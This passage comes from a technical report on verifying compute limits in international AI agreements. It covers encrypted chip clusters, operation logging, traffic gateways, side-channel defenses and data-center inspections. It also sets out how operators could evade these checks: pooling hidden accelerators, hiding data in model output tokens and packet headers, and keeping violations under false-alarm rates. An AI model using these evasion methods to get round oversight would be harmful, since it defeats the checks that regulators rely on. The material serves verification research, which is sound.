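A negative number means the operator would get a better model by leaving out the hidden accelerators. Even hidden accelerators as fast as the governed ones help only when the merging loss is below 6.7%.

Values of e close to 100% seem achievable with similar chips. Decoupled DiLoCo reports a run that temporarily added groups to do half of the work at twice the normal speed. Training took 75% of the normal time, as expected at perfect efficiency, and test results stayed about the same.

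The merging loss is harder to estimate. In Douillard and colleagues' test with two groups, the model's loss matched that of the ordinary run to two decimal places. But near the end of that run, a difference of 0.01 corresponded to about 12% of the training text, so rounding alone could hide a merging loss of several percent. The groups in these tests were also similar in size, while the imaginary operator would merge a large governed group with a small hidden one.

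Merging losses matter less when the hidden cluster is larger. If an operator had 10,000 governed accelerators and 10,000 equally fast hidden ones, then even at the 77% efficiency in the test with four groups, the combined cluster would do the work of 15,400 accelerators, an effective addition of 5,400. An operator with only a few hidden accelerators would do better to use them to generate answers for reinforcement learning, which has no merging loss and gives an effective addition of e × U.

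Legal thresholds set in FLOP include every operation, even those that merging wastes. The 2,150 hidden accelerators would therefore bring the imaginary site's run to 10^26 FLOP however inefficient the merging was. With a merging loss of 7%, the operator would cross the threshold and still get a slightly worse model than the governed accelerators could have trained alone.

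## Can governed chips refuse to work with undisclosed ones?

Hidden accelerators can join a governed training run only if the governed chips accept their data. Designers could build chips that exchange data only with devices they can identify, which would remove one premise of the argument that no protocol can rule out hidden chips.

### Fixed sets and adjustable caps

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, proposed fixed sets of chips in 2024. As O'Gara and colleagues describe the design, the manufacturer assembles chips into a pod and authorizes each chip to connect at high speed only to the others in that pod. The design relies on a root of trust, a protected component that the chip's security checks depend on. The chips stop working if they detect a change, such as altered firmware or an extra chip in the pod. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*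 suggests selling chips in fixed sets to enforce export restrictions.

A pod still needs some connection to the outside, and the design depends on how low its bandwidth is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of more than 400 Gbit/s inside the pod and 1 Mbit/s to other chips. At 1 Mbit/s, sending one 4-bit update of a 100-billion-parameter model takes more than four and a half days. With the compression used in *Covenant-72B*, it takes about six hours, which is the time needed for 2,200 training steps of 10 seconds each, whereas the Covenant-72B run merged updates every 30 steps.

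The limit has to apply to the whole pod. If each chip in a pod of 100 had its own 1 Mbit/s limit, the pod could merge compressed updates every 22 steps. But a limit on the whole pod also slows honest users. If each of the 100 chips writes 1,000 tokens per second at 4 bytes per token, the pod needs 3.2 Mbit/s just to send its answers.

A fixed set doesn't remove the need for inspectors either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls for random inspections and security cameras to detect changes to the connections. It also recommends that regulators monitor the cable supply chain, in case someone has altered the approved slow cables to carry more data.

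The adjustable cap is a more flexible alternative that limits how many other chips each chip may communicate with. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks its partners' identities before exchanging data. Only a trusted authority, such as a regulator, can change a chip's limit, and the chip drops connections if the authority lowers it. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an attacker might tamper with this mechanism or send the chip a false instruction to raise its limit.

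Limiting how many partners each chip can have doesn't necessarily limit the size of the cluster. Chips are often arranged in a ring to average gradients, and each chip in a ring has only two partners, however many chips there are. The authority therefore has to approve the whole cluster, not just the number of connections at each chip.

### Encrypted cluster formation

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by James Petrie and Onni Aarne, describes a way for governed chips to refuse to work with undisclosed ones. It develops flexHEG, a proposal that Petrie, Aarne and colleagues set out a year earlier in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024). In this design, each accelerator sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small computer that checks whether the accelerator follows agreed rules. An interlock on the data path gives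 the guarantee processor access to all data that enters or leaves the enclosure.

The chips form a cluster in seven steps:

1. The operator declares which chips will send data to which others, and identifies each one.
2. Each guarantee processor uses this declaration to list the chips it needs to send data to.
3. It looks up their public keys. In one version, it asks an outside authority, which sends the keys with a certificate of approval and can set limits on bandwidth or time. In the other version, it uses a table stored on the device and needs no approval.
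4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the hardware that encrypts outgoing data.
5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key. They can also check that the authority has approved the sender.
7. They load the session key into the hardware that decrypts incoming data.

An undisclosed accelerator has no approved public key, so it never gets a session key it can decrypt. It can't read the governed chips' traffic. It also can't send them anything they will accept, because each message needs an authentication code that only holders of the session key can calculate.

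The choice in step 3 determines how much the verifier learns. With local tables, governed chips work only with other governed chips, but the operator can connect as many of them as it likes. With an outside authority, the operator must report the whole cluster before work begins, and the authority can refuse to approve a cluster above the limit.

Rival states may not agree on who should run the key service. Petrie and Aarne suggest each party that monitors manufacturing could publish its own table of keys, so anyone can check whether the tables match.

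Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, because AI chips often send the same data to many others. In a cluster of 30,000 chips, a separate key for every pair could require 450 million keys. However, an attacker who compromises one chip can read or fake messages from every chip that sends data to it. To make faking harder, senders could occasionally sign a summary of their past messages with their own private keys.

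Some network switches do calculations on the data passing through them, such as adding up gradients. These switches would have to become governed devices too, since they can't do calculations on data they can't decrypt.

### The cost of encryption

Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating a byte takes about 75 operations. An H100 can do 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit integers, so encrypting b bytes per second requires a share of

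75 × b / (1.98 × 10^15)

of its computing power.

| Encrypted traffic | Bandwidth | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 3% |
| Accelerator's memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11% |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |

Their printed formula for PCIe mistakenly uses the memory bandwidth, which would give 11%. The 0.5% result is correct for the PCIe bandwidth of 128 GB/s that they give elsewhere.

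A dedicated encryption circuit would leave the accelerator's own computing power free, but would take up space and use energy. Many network cards already have such circuits, which handle up to 800 Gbit/s, but NVLink on an H100 carries nine times as much traffic.

NVIDIA's newer chips allow a comparison with real hardware, although the available measurements are of lost bandwidth rather than lost computing power. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* tested encrypted NVLink on four B200s. Encryption reduced the bandwidth of direct transfers between GPUs by 11% to 18%. For the operation that adds up results from all four GPUs, bandwidth fell from 185 to 156 GB/s, or 16%, though the paper prints 10%. Small writes to another GPU took about four times as long to arrive. This delay is a particular problem for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token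 to a few specialized parts of the network.

The effect on training depends on how long the chips wait for each other. If they spend 20% of each training step waiting for such sums, the drop from 185 to 156 GB/s makes the step 3.7% longer. For the imaginary site, that is like losing about 1,070 of its 30,000 accelerators.

Hardware that can't encrypt everything could check a random sample of the traffic. In Petrie and Aarne's version, every block of data carries what looks like a signature, but only some signatures are real. The sender and receiver share a secret that determines which are real, and the receiver checks some of the real ones. If it checks one block in 1,000, an operator who inserts 4,600 false blocks has a 99% chance of being caught. Hidden chips sending gradients would soon exceed that number, because gradients are large. But this method leaves the data unencrypted, so hidden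 chips could still read what the governed chips send.

### Counting operations by origin

Encrypted cluster formation controls which chips take part in a job, but an operator could still split one long training run into several that look unrelated. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose counting all the operations that could have influenced a piece of data, wherever they took place.

Each interlock keeps a log with one entry for every source. At the start of a job, the operator turns the accelerators off and on again to erase stored data. Each interlock then gives itself a new session identifier and sets its own count to zero. As its accelerator works, the interlock increases the count based on the chip's performance counters, program code or power use.

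Whenever the interlock sends data, it puts its whole log in front. The receiving interlock adds any sources missing from its own log. If a source appears in both, it keeps the higher count:

new count for source s = max(own count for s, received count for s).

The sum over all sources is the number of operations that could have contributed to the data.

Logging each chip's operations in a separate entry prevents double counting. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept only a running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add that to its own 2,000 to get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log contains 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B, for the correct total of 3,000.

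The log remains small. Each accelerator's entry needs 16 bytes for the identifier and 12 for the count, so Petrie and Aarne estimate about 30 MB for a million sources. The imaginary site's log would be less than 1 MB.

During a long message, an accelerator could keep computing after it sends its log and add the results to the message. The interlock therefore reports in advance how many more operations might affect the message, and stops the transfer if the accelerator exceeds that number.

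The method can overcount, but it is designed not to undercount. If a chip does 10^22 operations on one task and then passes a single number to a second task, the log for the second task includes all 10^22 operations. An honest operator can avoid this overcounting by restarting chips between jobs. Restarting gives a dishonest operator little advantage, because any data saved from the earlier job counts as outside data when it is reloaded.

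### Explaining or delaying outside data

Training needs outside data, such as text from the web, and an operator could include results from hidden chips in that data. The interlock therefore logs a hash of everything that enters from outside, along with the amount of data. An auditor can later inspect the data, perhaps by sampling it and checking the sources, and certify that people produced it. If the data came from another governed job, it can carry a signed copy of that job's log, so that the job's operations are counted too.

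The alternative is to delay outside data. The operator has to show that a hash of the data existed some time before the data entered the cluster, for example by having sent the hash to an auditor or published it on a public blockchain. The auditor doesn't have to see the data.

Petrie and Aarne give the example of a system that stops each run at 10^26 FLOP and delays outside data by three months. To reach 10^27 FLOP, a developer has to save the model, wait and resume training in a new run. They count ten restarts, which take at least 30 months, though ten runs need only nine restarts, or 27 months of waiting. At the imaginary site, each run would last about 97 days, so the ten runs and the delays between them would take nearly five years.

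Petrie and Aarne suggest that a delay of even a few seconds could be enough to stop hidden chips from working alongside governed ones. That may be true of ordinary data parallelism, but Douillard and colleagues' method lost little when updates arrived 10 steps late, which could be 100 seconds. The delay would have to be much longer to prevent this kind of cooperation.

A long delay is impractical for data such as users' questions, so the system could accept small amounts without an explanation and count them toward a total allowance. This allowance can be small enough to block low-communication training. If hidden chips send a compressed update for a 100-billion-parameter model every 30 steps, they send about 26,000 updates in 90 days, or 70 TB. An allowance of 100 GB would let in only 37 updates.

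### From hidden chips to unexplained data

These designs aim to show that no unexplained data entered the governed chips, rather than that no other chips are attached. The governed chips can provide evidence about incoming data because all of it has to pass through their interlocks. A hidden chip can stay hidden if it sends them nothing, but then it can't contribute to their work.

This relaxes the requirement for an upper bound on hidden chips. Without the interlocks, a single run could use up to |A| + u chips (the attested ones plus the most that could be undisclosed). If the governed chips accept nothing from the others, the largest run that either group can do alone uses

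max(|A|, u)

chips. At the imaginary site, that reduces the maximum from 32,150 to 30,000. To reach 10^26 FLOP in 90 days with hidden chips, the operator would need about 32,000 of them instead of 2,150. For a developer that has declared 90% of the amount at which the EU's threshold applies, the number of hidden chips needed rises from 320 to 3,200.

If governed chips refuse to work with undisclosed ones, that does not help enforce limits on the total number of chips a company or country owns, because the undisclosed chips (u) still count in full. Strict training bans are also hard to enforce this way, because the 2,150 undisclosed accelerators could do 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days without any governed chips, more than six times the limit in the Scher agreement.

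The claim also covers only data that enters the governed chips, not data that leaves them. Suppose the imaginary site trains a model with 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP on its governed chips, then copies the weights to the hidden ones and trains for another 90 days. The total reaches 10^26 FLOP even though no data from the hidden chips has entered the governed ones. To prevent this, the interlocks would have to encrypt the weights so that only governed chips could use them.

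Developers may want that anyway, as protection against theft. But *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of security requirements for AI systems, finds that current products can't prevent composition attacks, which combine several permitted operations to get data out. It suggests allowing only programs that have been checked for such leaks, both individually and in combination.

Another gap is that hidden accelerators could write ordinary-looking training text, which an auditor would have to distinguish from human text. If 1% of the documents came from hidden chips and the auditor always recognized them, a random sample of 459 documents would have a 99% chance of including one. If the auditor recognized only one in 20 of them, the sample would need about 9,200 documents for the same chance of catching one. A larger sample doesn't help if the auditor can't tell the difference at all,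 or if the developer can plausibly say that it collected the machine-written text from public websites.

Even a very small allowance for unexplained data lets in some useful information. Hidden chips could test 1,000 settings for a training run and pass on the number of the best one, which takes only 10 bits no matter how much computation the tests required. The data limit mainly prevents the hidden chips from exchanging gradients or weights, which are much larger.

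All of this depends on the interlocks being hard to subvert. An operator that subverts a few of them could use those chips as bridges to undisclosed ones and give a false origin for the data they bring in. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small circuits through each chip so that there is no single component to attack. Each circuit would control an essential function and need regular authorization to keep working. That design controls whether a chip runs, not which chips it works with. A manufacturer could apply the same principle to an interlock, but only in new chips.

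### Replacing failed chips

Large clusters need constant repairs. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or nearly nine a day. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. Not all such problems require a new chip, but a cluster that can't accept replacement chips would gradually shrink.

Replacing failed chips is hardest in fixed sets, whose purpose is to keep new chips out. O'Gara and colleagues leave open whether anyone can update a pod's list of members securely. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding spare accelerators to a sealed enclosure, much as solid-state drives contain spare memory. If 5% of the chips failed permanently each year, a sealed rack of 72 would lose about 13 in four years. Spares are easier to use in a rack where all chips connect through central switches than in Google's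 TPU grids, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between the others.

Encrypted cluster formation handles replacements better. The operator declares a new network that includes the replacement chip, and the authority approves it. The operator might keep a supposedly broken chip for secret use, but that chip still can't exchange data with ungoverned ones as long as its interlock is intact.

### Chips that lack the parts

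Existing accelerators have no interlock. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add one to all leading designs. Older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, so the total is roughly four to eight years from when manufacturers start work.

The older chips could still work with each other during that time, so the verifier would need a separate limit on their number. That limit could be looser than before if the governed chips refused to work with the older ones.

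A faster option is to replace the network card, which already carries data between servers. Petrie and Aarne consider it the most promising part for outsiders to modify. But NVLink traffic doesn't pass through the network card, so the enclosure would have to surround every accelerator that shares an NVLink connection, which can be a whole rack in NVIDIA's current designs. Large cloud companies also have their own network hardware and security systems, which Petrie and Aarne expect would be costly to replace.

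### Can rivals trust the same hardware?

A government has reason to distrust a guarantee processor that its rival helped to design, because the rival could have left a weakness that lets it evade the rules or added a hidden function that sabotages other countries' accelerators. Petrie and Aarne warn that weaknesses such as an enclosure's vulnerability to one type of laser attack could be very hard to rule out.

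One proposal is to publish the design of the guarantee processor and compare it with scans of randomly selected chips. Each device could also contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, which run the same program and decide by majority vote. The other two would outvote one bad processor, but a coordinated attack on two would succeed. Rule changes could require signatures from several governments, so that no government could tighten or remove the rules alone.

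The accelerator can remain secret because the interlock treats it as a black box. This would make the method easier to use with chips from several countries. But counting operations still requires information from inside the accelerator or an estimate based on its power use.

Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. A state might have to break only a few enclosures to restore a few hidden chips' access to a governed cluster, but thousands to remove the restrictions from a whole cluster.

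### What has been built by late 2026

Several of the components exist, including encryption in NVIDIA's newer GPUs and in ordinary network cards, but they don't limit how many machines an operator can connect.

The complete interlock is at an earlier stage. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls flexHEG devices "conceptual" and recommends pursuing fixed sets in parallel to reduce near-term risk. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures an accelerator's power use from outside. It may help check what a chip is doing, but it doesn't control which other chips it works with.

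Some of the same features have begun to appear in security standards. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* includes encrypted connections between accelerators, tamper protection and built-in device identities. It advises organizations to approach manufacturers while they are still planning a chip, because security hardware takes years to develop.

Petrie and Aarne estimated in April 2025 that an outside group could develop a working system for $10 million to $100 million. They expected deployment within two to four years if the system was easy to fit to existing hardware. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait until manufacturers built the system into new accelerators.

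## Can monitoring every cable out of a data center supply the bound?

Manufacturers would need years to add interlocks to most accelerators. A verifier could instead leave the chips unchanged and monitor the cables that connect the data center to the outside world. These cables are few and carry far less data than the links between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Naci Cankaya and colleagues, describes a gateway device that would monitor them.

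### How the gateway works

Networks carry data in packets, each with contents and a header that holds addresses and other delivery information. Traffic from the internet usually arrives encrypted, and equipment at the edge of the data center decrypts it. Cankaya and colleagues put the gateway just behind that equipment, so all incoming data passes through it before reaching the servers. Outgoing data takes the same route in reverse.

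The gateway first cleans the headers, because senders can hide messages in some of the values they choose for them. For example, a sender that picks port number 5000 or 5001 for each connection transmits one hidden bit per connection, or about 10 MB a day at 1,000 connections per second. The gateway replaces the port number with a random one and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right program. It also holds packets for a few milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the sender cannot hide messages in the gaps between them.

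Whoever supplied the random numbers could hide messages in them too, so the prover and verifier generate them together. Each side picks a secret number and commits to it by sending a hash. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them. Neither side can control the result, because each committed before seeing the other's number.

The gateway also hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the prover stores the originals. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a data center with 100,000 GPUs would have to store at most 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data center. The imaginary site with 30,000 accelerators would need about €7 million of drives. These estimates are pessimistic because they assume that the site sends every token in its own packet with about 200 bytes of packaging.

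The verifier can later pick any hash and challenge the prover to produce the original data. The prover sends the data to an isolated computing facility, which checks that it matches the hash and repeats the declared computation to see whether it gives the same output. The verifier gets the results of these checks but never sees the model or the customers' data.

Each group of packets has to be large enough that the verifier can't guess its contents from the hash. A language model typically chooses from about 200,000 tokens, so the verifier could hash them all and look up any hash that covers only one token. Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least ten tokens per message or hashing 100 packets at a time.

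### Splitters instead of a shared processor

Rival states would find a shared processor in the gateway as hard to trust as a shared guarantee processor. The design therefore uses passive optical splitters, which copy the light in a fiber. The simplest kind is made of fused glass fibers and has no transistors or software, so inspectors from both sides can check it.

A splitter on the cable to the verifier gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. The prover calculates the same hashes from its own records and compares them with the copy, which would reveal any extra data leaving the gateway. Other splitters let each side check that the gateway has cleaned the headers correctly. Each side has to trust only its own processors and the glass splitters.

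### What random challenges can catch

If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier challenges k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Cankaya and colleagues give an example in which 0.1% of records are misreported and 3,200 challenges have about a 96% chance of catching at least one. The number of challenges needed depends on the fraction of records misreported but not on the total traffic, so a larger data center doesn't need more.

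This works well against hidden chips that exchange data with the site throughout a training run. Suppose half of the imaginary site's accelerators serve customers and send out 6 GB per second. The other half trains the 100-billion-parameter model with hidden chips in another building, and the operator disguises the updates, compressed to 2.7 GB each, as answers to customers. If the site sends one every five minutes, the updates make up 0.15% of outgoing data. If each hash covers the same amount of data, 3,200 challenges have a 99% chance of finding part of an update.

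A single transfer is much harder to find. If the operator sends out a finished model once, in a 50 GB file, the file makes up about a millionth of the site's outgoing data over 90 days. With the same 3,200 challenges, the verifier would have a 0.3% chance of finding it, and would need about 2.8 million challenges to raise that chance to 95%.

### Chips outside the boundary and chips inside it

Whether the gateway supplies an upper bound depends on where the hidden chips are. Let h be the number of hidden chips inside the monitored site, and u the number elsewhere. Without a gateway, one training run could use up to |A| + h + u chips. If the verifier can account for all traffic across the boundary, the chips elsewhere can't work with those at the site, and the largest run uses

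max(|A| + h, u)

chips. If the operator of the imaginary site keeps its 2,150 undisclosed accelerators in another building, the maximum is 30,000, as with interlocks. If it keeps them in a side room at the site, the maximum is 32,150, because they can exchange data with the attested chips without sending anything through the gateway.

The gateway provides no information about h. Cankaya and colleagues argue that if enough checks succeed, the verifier can be confident that the cluster had no time or computing power left for hidden work. But these checks, like compute accounting, cover only the declared accelerators, so the 2,150 undisclosed ones could still train another model.

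The gateway would still make that other model less useful. The operator couldn't secretly use it to answer customers, because the answers wouldn't match when the verifier's facility repeated the work with the declared model. But a training ban applies even if the model never leaves the building. Some results are also small enough to smuggle out, and Cankaya and colleagues think trying to stop every bit of data is probably futile.

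The design limits hidden messages only in outgoing data. Customers can send almost any text or file, so an operator could hide instructions or training data in what looks like a customer's request. Cankaya acknowledges on the blog nacicankaya that the device can therefore stop people from exporting the results of secret work, but not from directing and running that work inside the data center. Hidden chips elsewhere could also send in training text this way, but to merge updates regularly, they would also need to receive data from the site.

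### What could still leak through the gateway

Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much hidden data could get past the gateway in the worst case.

| Where the operator hides data | Maximum rate | Proposed countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of words in AI answers | 40 Mbit/s for 200,000 GPUs | Repeat the computation exactly, or add noise |
| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond period | About 2 kbit/s per 100 Gbit/s link | Fix the number of packets per connection |
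| Pretended hardware failures | About 1 kbit per day for 200,000 GPUs | Look for unusual failure rates, or add fake failures |

The order of packets from different connections could carry even more information than the number of packets, so the gateway would also have to put them in a fixed order.

AI answers are the largest remaining channel because of rounding. An accelerator's results can differ slightly depending on the order in which it adds numbers, and a small difference sometimes changes the next token. If the verifier's facility tolerates such differences, the operator can choose between acceptable tokens and hide about 0.1 bits per token.

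At full capacity, the imaginary site could leak 6 Mbit/s this way, which would send out the 100-billion-parameter model in about three days. If only half the accelerators served customers, sending a compressed update to hidden chips elsewhere would take two hours, enough time for 720 training steps. Some low-communication training runs go 500 steps between merges, which is not much less, so the gateway wouldn't clearly rule out pooled training until the facility could repeat computations exactly.

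Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that exact repetition is possible. The overview is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organization. The operator would record the hardware model, the software versions, the exact weights, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya has used this kind of information to reproduce the rounding of a 4-billion-parameter model in software.

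A reader of the forum version, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, objected that a single unpredictable component would prevent exact repetition. After Cankaya pointed out that common software for running models already gives repeatable results, the reader accepted this for inference but not for training. In training, each step depends on the one before, which makes it harder to check a small sample. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

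### Adding taps between servers

Taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, would divide the data center into smaller monitored areas if placed inside it, so fewer hidden chips could work with attested ones unnoticed. For inference, Cankaya suggests areas as small as a pod of a few hundred accelerators, since a pod that size can run a whole model without exchanging much data with other pods. If each pod had eight racks of 72 accelerators, the imaginary site would have 53 pods. Any data exchanged between a pod and chips in a side room would then pass through a tap.

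The number of hidden chips inside each pod would remain unknown. The overview also proposes memory erasure and a form of compute accounting, but both depend on knowing what hardware the pod contains. Erasing a pod's memory would take tens of minutes, or hours if the erasure includes the built-in drives.

Training is harder to monitor than inference because the pods have to exchange gradients. The verifier must either treat the whole training cluster as one area or install taps that can handle this traffic. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) estimates that optical taps inside a data center would cost 0.2% to 1.5% of the site's total cost, compared with less than 0.01% for taps at its edge.

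The taps inside could save money by recording a random sample of the traffic. Suppose the verifier monitors a new random 1% of the links each minute, and one link carries an update to hidden chips every five minutes. The verifier would have about a 0.2% chance of recording an update in any given minute, and a 99% chance of recording at least one within 38 hours. It could therefore detect the hidden chips early in a 90-day training run, provided it could recognize the update as undeclared.

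Passive splitters don't work on the copper cables that connect chips within a rack. A device would have to receive the signal and resend it, which adds a delay, and Cankaya expects that manufacturing couldn't start for at least a year. Taps on the optical links between racks would miss an undisclosed accelerator that shares a rack with attested ones and communicates with them only over copper.

### Limiting bandwidth instead of recording traffic

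Later work under MIRI's supervision tests a simpler method, which measures how much traffic passes between servers without recording its contents. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) used two servers with two A100s each. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 GB per second between the servers. Text generation averaged about 10 kB per second, and image generation peaked at 700 kB per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that a limit of 1 MB per second would allow inference but stop training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. One practical problem is that loading a model onto the chips also exceeds this limit.

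They then tried to evade the limit with DiLoCo, merging the two servers' models every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but they report that the limit still held. They note that newer methods may need even less communication. With the compression used in *Covenant-72B*, two groups could merge a 100-billion-parameter model every 270 steps at 1 MB per second.

The measurements came from software on the servers. The operator has to attest that this software covers every link between servers, which is another claim of completeness. An undisclosed link wouldn't appear in the totals.

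### Closing the other routes

The gateway and the taps are useful only if the operator can't send data around them. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone physically monitors the site to prevent this, and treat the method of monitoring as a separate problem. An operator could install an unmonitored cable, which inspectors would have to find, or send data by other physical means, such as radio waves or vibrations.

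MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes ways to limit these effects. It doesn't try to block every signal, but aims to keep the total below about 10 kbit/s. At 5 kbit/s, the 2.7 GB update would take 50 days to send. The proposal rests on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the maximum data rate C of a channel with frequency range B, signal power S and noise power N:

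C = B × log₂(1 + S/N).

The verifier can reduce C by weakening the signal or adding noise. To limit a 1 GHz frequency range to 1 kbit/s, for example, the signal has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. MIRI combines several defenses to achieve this:

- Sheet-metal enclosures around each pod, and metal plates between racks, block radio signals and airborne sound.
- Transmitters controlled by the verifier add unpredictable radio noise. Sensors listen for other signals while the noise pauses, or subtract the known noise from what they receive.
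- Filters on the power cables remove most signals, and added noise covers the frequencies that the filters let through.
- Air gaps and vibration-absorbing mounts separate the racks. Cooling water falls through air in a transparent tank, which interrupts signals in the water and exposes hidden cables.
- Equipment at the edge of each pod converts light signals to electrical ones and back, to remove anything hidden in the light itself.
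- Guards control access, and inspectors make unannounced visits, sometimes taking equipment apart.

MIRI estimates that materials would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for a pod of eight racks, or 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price. Guards and inspections would cost extra, and taking ten racks apart could destroy equipment worth tens of millions of dollars.

The proposal comes from a three-week research project, and nobody has built a prototype. The author is unsure what the power filters would cost in large numbers, or whether even a destructive inspection would reveal the best-hidden components. The case for the defenses also depends on the operator cheating only when the risk of discovery is low. An operator willing to break the agreement openly could remove the defenses.

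These defenses would also do little good while a site could more easily send data out by hiding it in AI answers. The imaginary site could hide up to 6 Mbit/s in its answers, more than 1,000 times the 5 kbit/s that might leak through the walls.

### What nobody has shown at full scale

Parts of the system exist. The Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic, and researchers have built header-cleaning equipment that handles 100 Gbit/s. But Cankaya and colleagues have tested their gateway only in a software simulation, at 39 Mbit/s. Under their assumptions, their hypothetical site would send out 96 Gbit/s at full capacity, about 2,500 times the tested rate. Cankaya considers a fixed circuit without software the best choice for the header-cleaning part under a treaty, but nobody has built one yet.

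It is also unclear whether an operator could account for everything that leaves a working data center. Besides answers to customers, the traffic includes file transfers, remote maintenance and messages from management software. Cankaya asks other researchers how much of this an operator could realistically account for. The low cost estimate for taps at the edge holds only if total traffic is no more than about 100 times the traffic from customers.

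Training across several sites would add another difficulty. A reader of the forum version suggested checking that the hashes of data leaving one monitored site match the hashes of data arriving at another. Cankaya replied that the links would carry huge amounts of data and be hard to secure, but that random sampling might work. Cankaya expects future clusters to be large enough to make multi-site training unnecessary.

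Another reader pointed out that the system fails if a government and its companies can build data centers that the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya agrees that this is very important, but considers it largely political and leaves it out of scope, as the gateway paper does. Even a perfect gateway would therefore put no upper limit on u.

Even at a monitored site, a failed check doesn't prove the operator cheated, since a hardware fault or software error can also cause a mismatch. One forum reader warned that an operator could keep its violations within the normal rate of false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore the alarms. The two sides would have to measure that rate in advance and agree on how to investigate failures, but the overview doesn't yet include a procedure for this.

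## What can physical inspection establish?

A gateway can account for the traffic that leaves a data center, but only a physical inspection can show that a side room holds no undisclosed accelerators. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) include data-center inspections among ten ways to check an agreement and describe them as a way to assess a site's size and hardware. They expect that inspectors could detect a banned training run only if the chips kept some kind of activity log. Inspectors can count chips without such logs, but they need a complete list of places to look.

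### From the floor plan to the chip

To check that a declaration is complete, inspectors have to start from the building and account for everything in it. Such an inspection could have six steps:

1. The operator hands over floor plans, cable diagrams and a list of every position that can hold a server, with the contents of each.
2. The inspectors measure the building inside and out and compare it with the plans. A gap between two walls may be an unlisted room.
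3. They follow the cables. Every data or power cable should end at a listed position or a listed exit from the building.
4. They count the occupied positions, whatever the labels on the machines say.
5. They pick positions at random, and the operator's technicians open the machines there in front of them.
6. They match each accelerator they find to an identity that has attested.

A printed serial number doesn't prove that a machine contains a particular accelerator, because anyone can copy a label. The inspector can instead send the machine a fresh nonce, check the signed reply, and send another nonce after a technician unplugs the machine. If the replies stop, they came from that machine or passed through it. Opening the machine then shows whether the accelerator is inside.

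Following the cables may not be enough to find the hidden accelerators. Groups of accelerators that merge their models only rarely can be connected by one thin fiber, and accelerators that only generate training text need no cable to the rest of the site. The survey of the rooms therefore has to be thorough. The 2,150 undisclosed accelerators at the imaginary site would fill 30 racks of 72. If each rack takes up 2.5 m², including its share of the aisles, the racks would need 75 m², about the size of a small apartment. The accelerators would also use electricity, which the inspectors could measure during the visit.

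### How many machines to open

In eight-chip servers, the 2,150 accelerators fill 269 machines and the 30,000 attested ones fill 3,750, for a total of 4,019 positions. Suppose the operator says that the 269 machines hold storage, and the inspectors don't yet know which positions the attestation reports come from. They open 50 machines at random. The chance that they miss all 269 is

(3,750 / 4,019) × (3,749 / 4,018) × … × (3,701 / 3,970) ≈ 3%,

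so they have a 97% chance of finding at least one. The odds are much worse for smaller violations. In the table, the site has 3,750 attested servers plus the undisclosed ones, and the last column is rounded.

| Undisclosed accelerators | Servers they fill | Chance that 50 openings find one | Openings needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,150 | 269 | 97% | 44 |
| 320 | 40 | 41% | 270 |
| 75 | 10 | 13% | 970 |
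| 8 | 1 | 1% | 3,560 |

The 320 accelerators in the second row would be enough to break the training ban in the Scher agreement within 90 days. Under the US remote-access rule, an operator that has already declared 90% of the limit would need 75 to exceed it.

A clean sample also gives the verifier a number for the upper bound. If n random openings among N positions find nothing, the verifier can be 95% confident that undisclosed servers occupy no more than about

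3N / n

of the positions. For 50 openings among 4,019 positions, that is about 240 servers, or 1,930 accelerators. Six times as many openings would reduce it to 40 servers, or 320 accelerators.

Inspectors can open far fewer machines if they first identify which ones sent the attestation reports. Suppose the site also has 331 genuine storage machines, so 600 positions have no attested accelerator. Opening ten of those 600 at random gives a better than 99% chance of finding at least one of the 269 disguised servers. If only 40 of the 600 hold accelerators, 42 openings give a 95% chance, compared with 270 in the table. Inspectors would still have to open some of the attested machines, because an operator could fit extra accelerators inside them.

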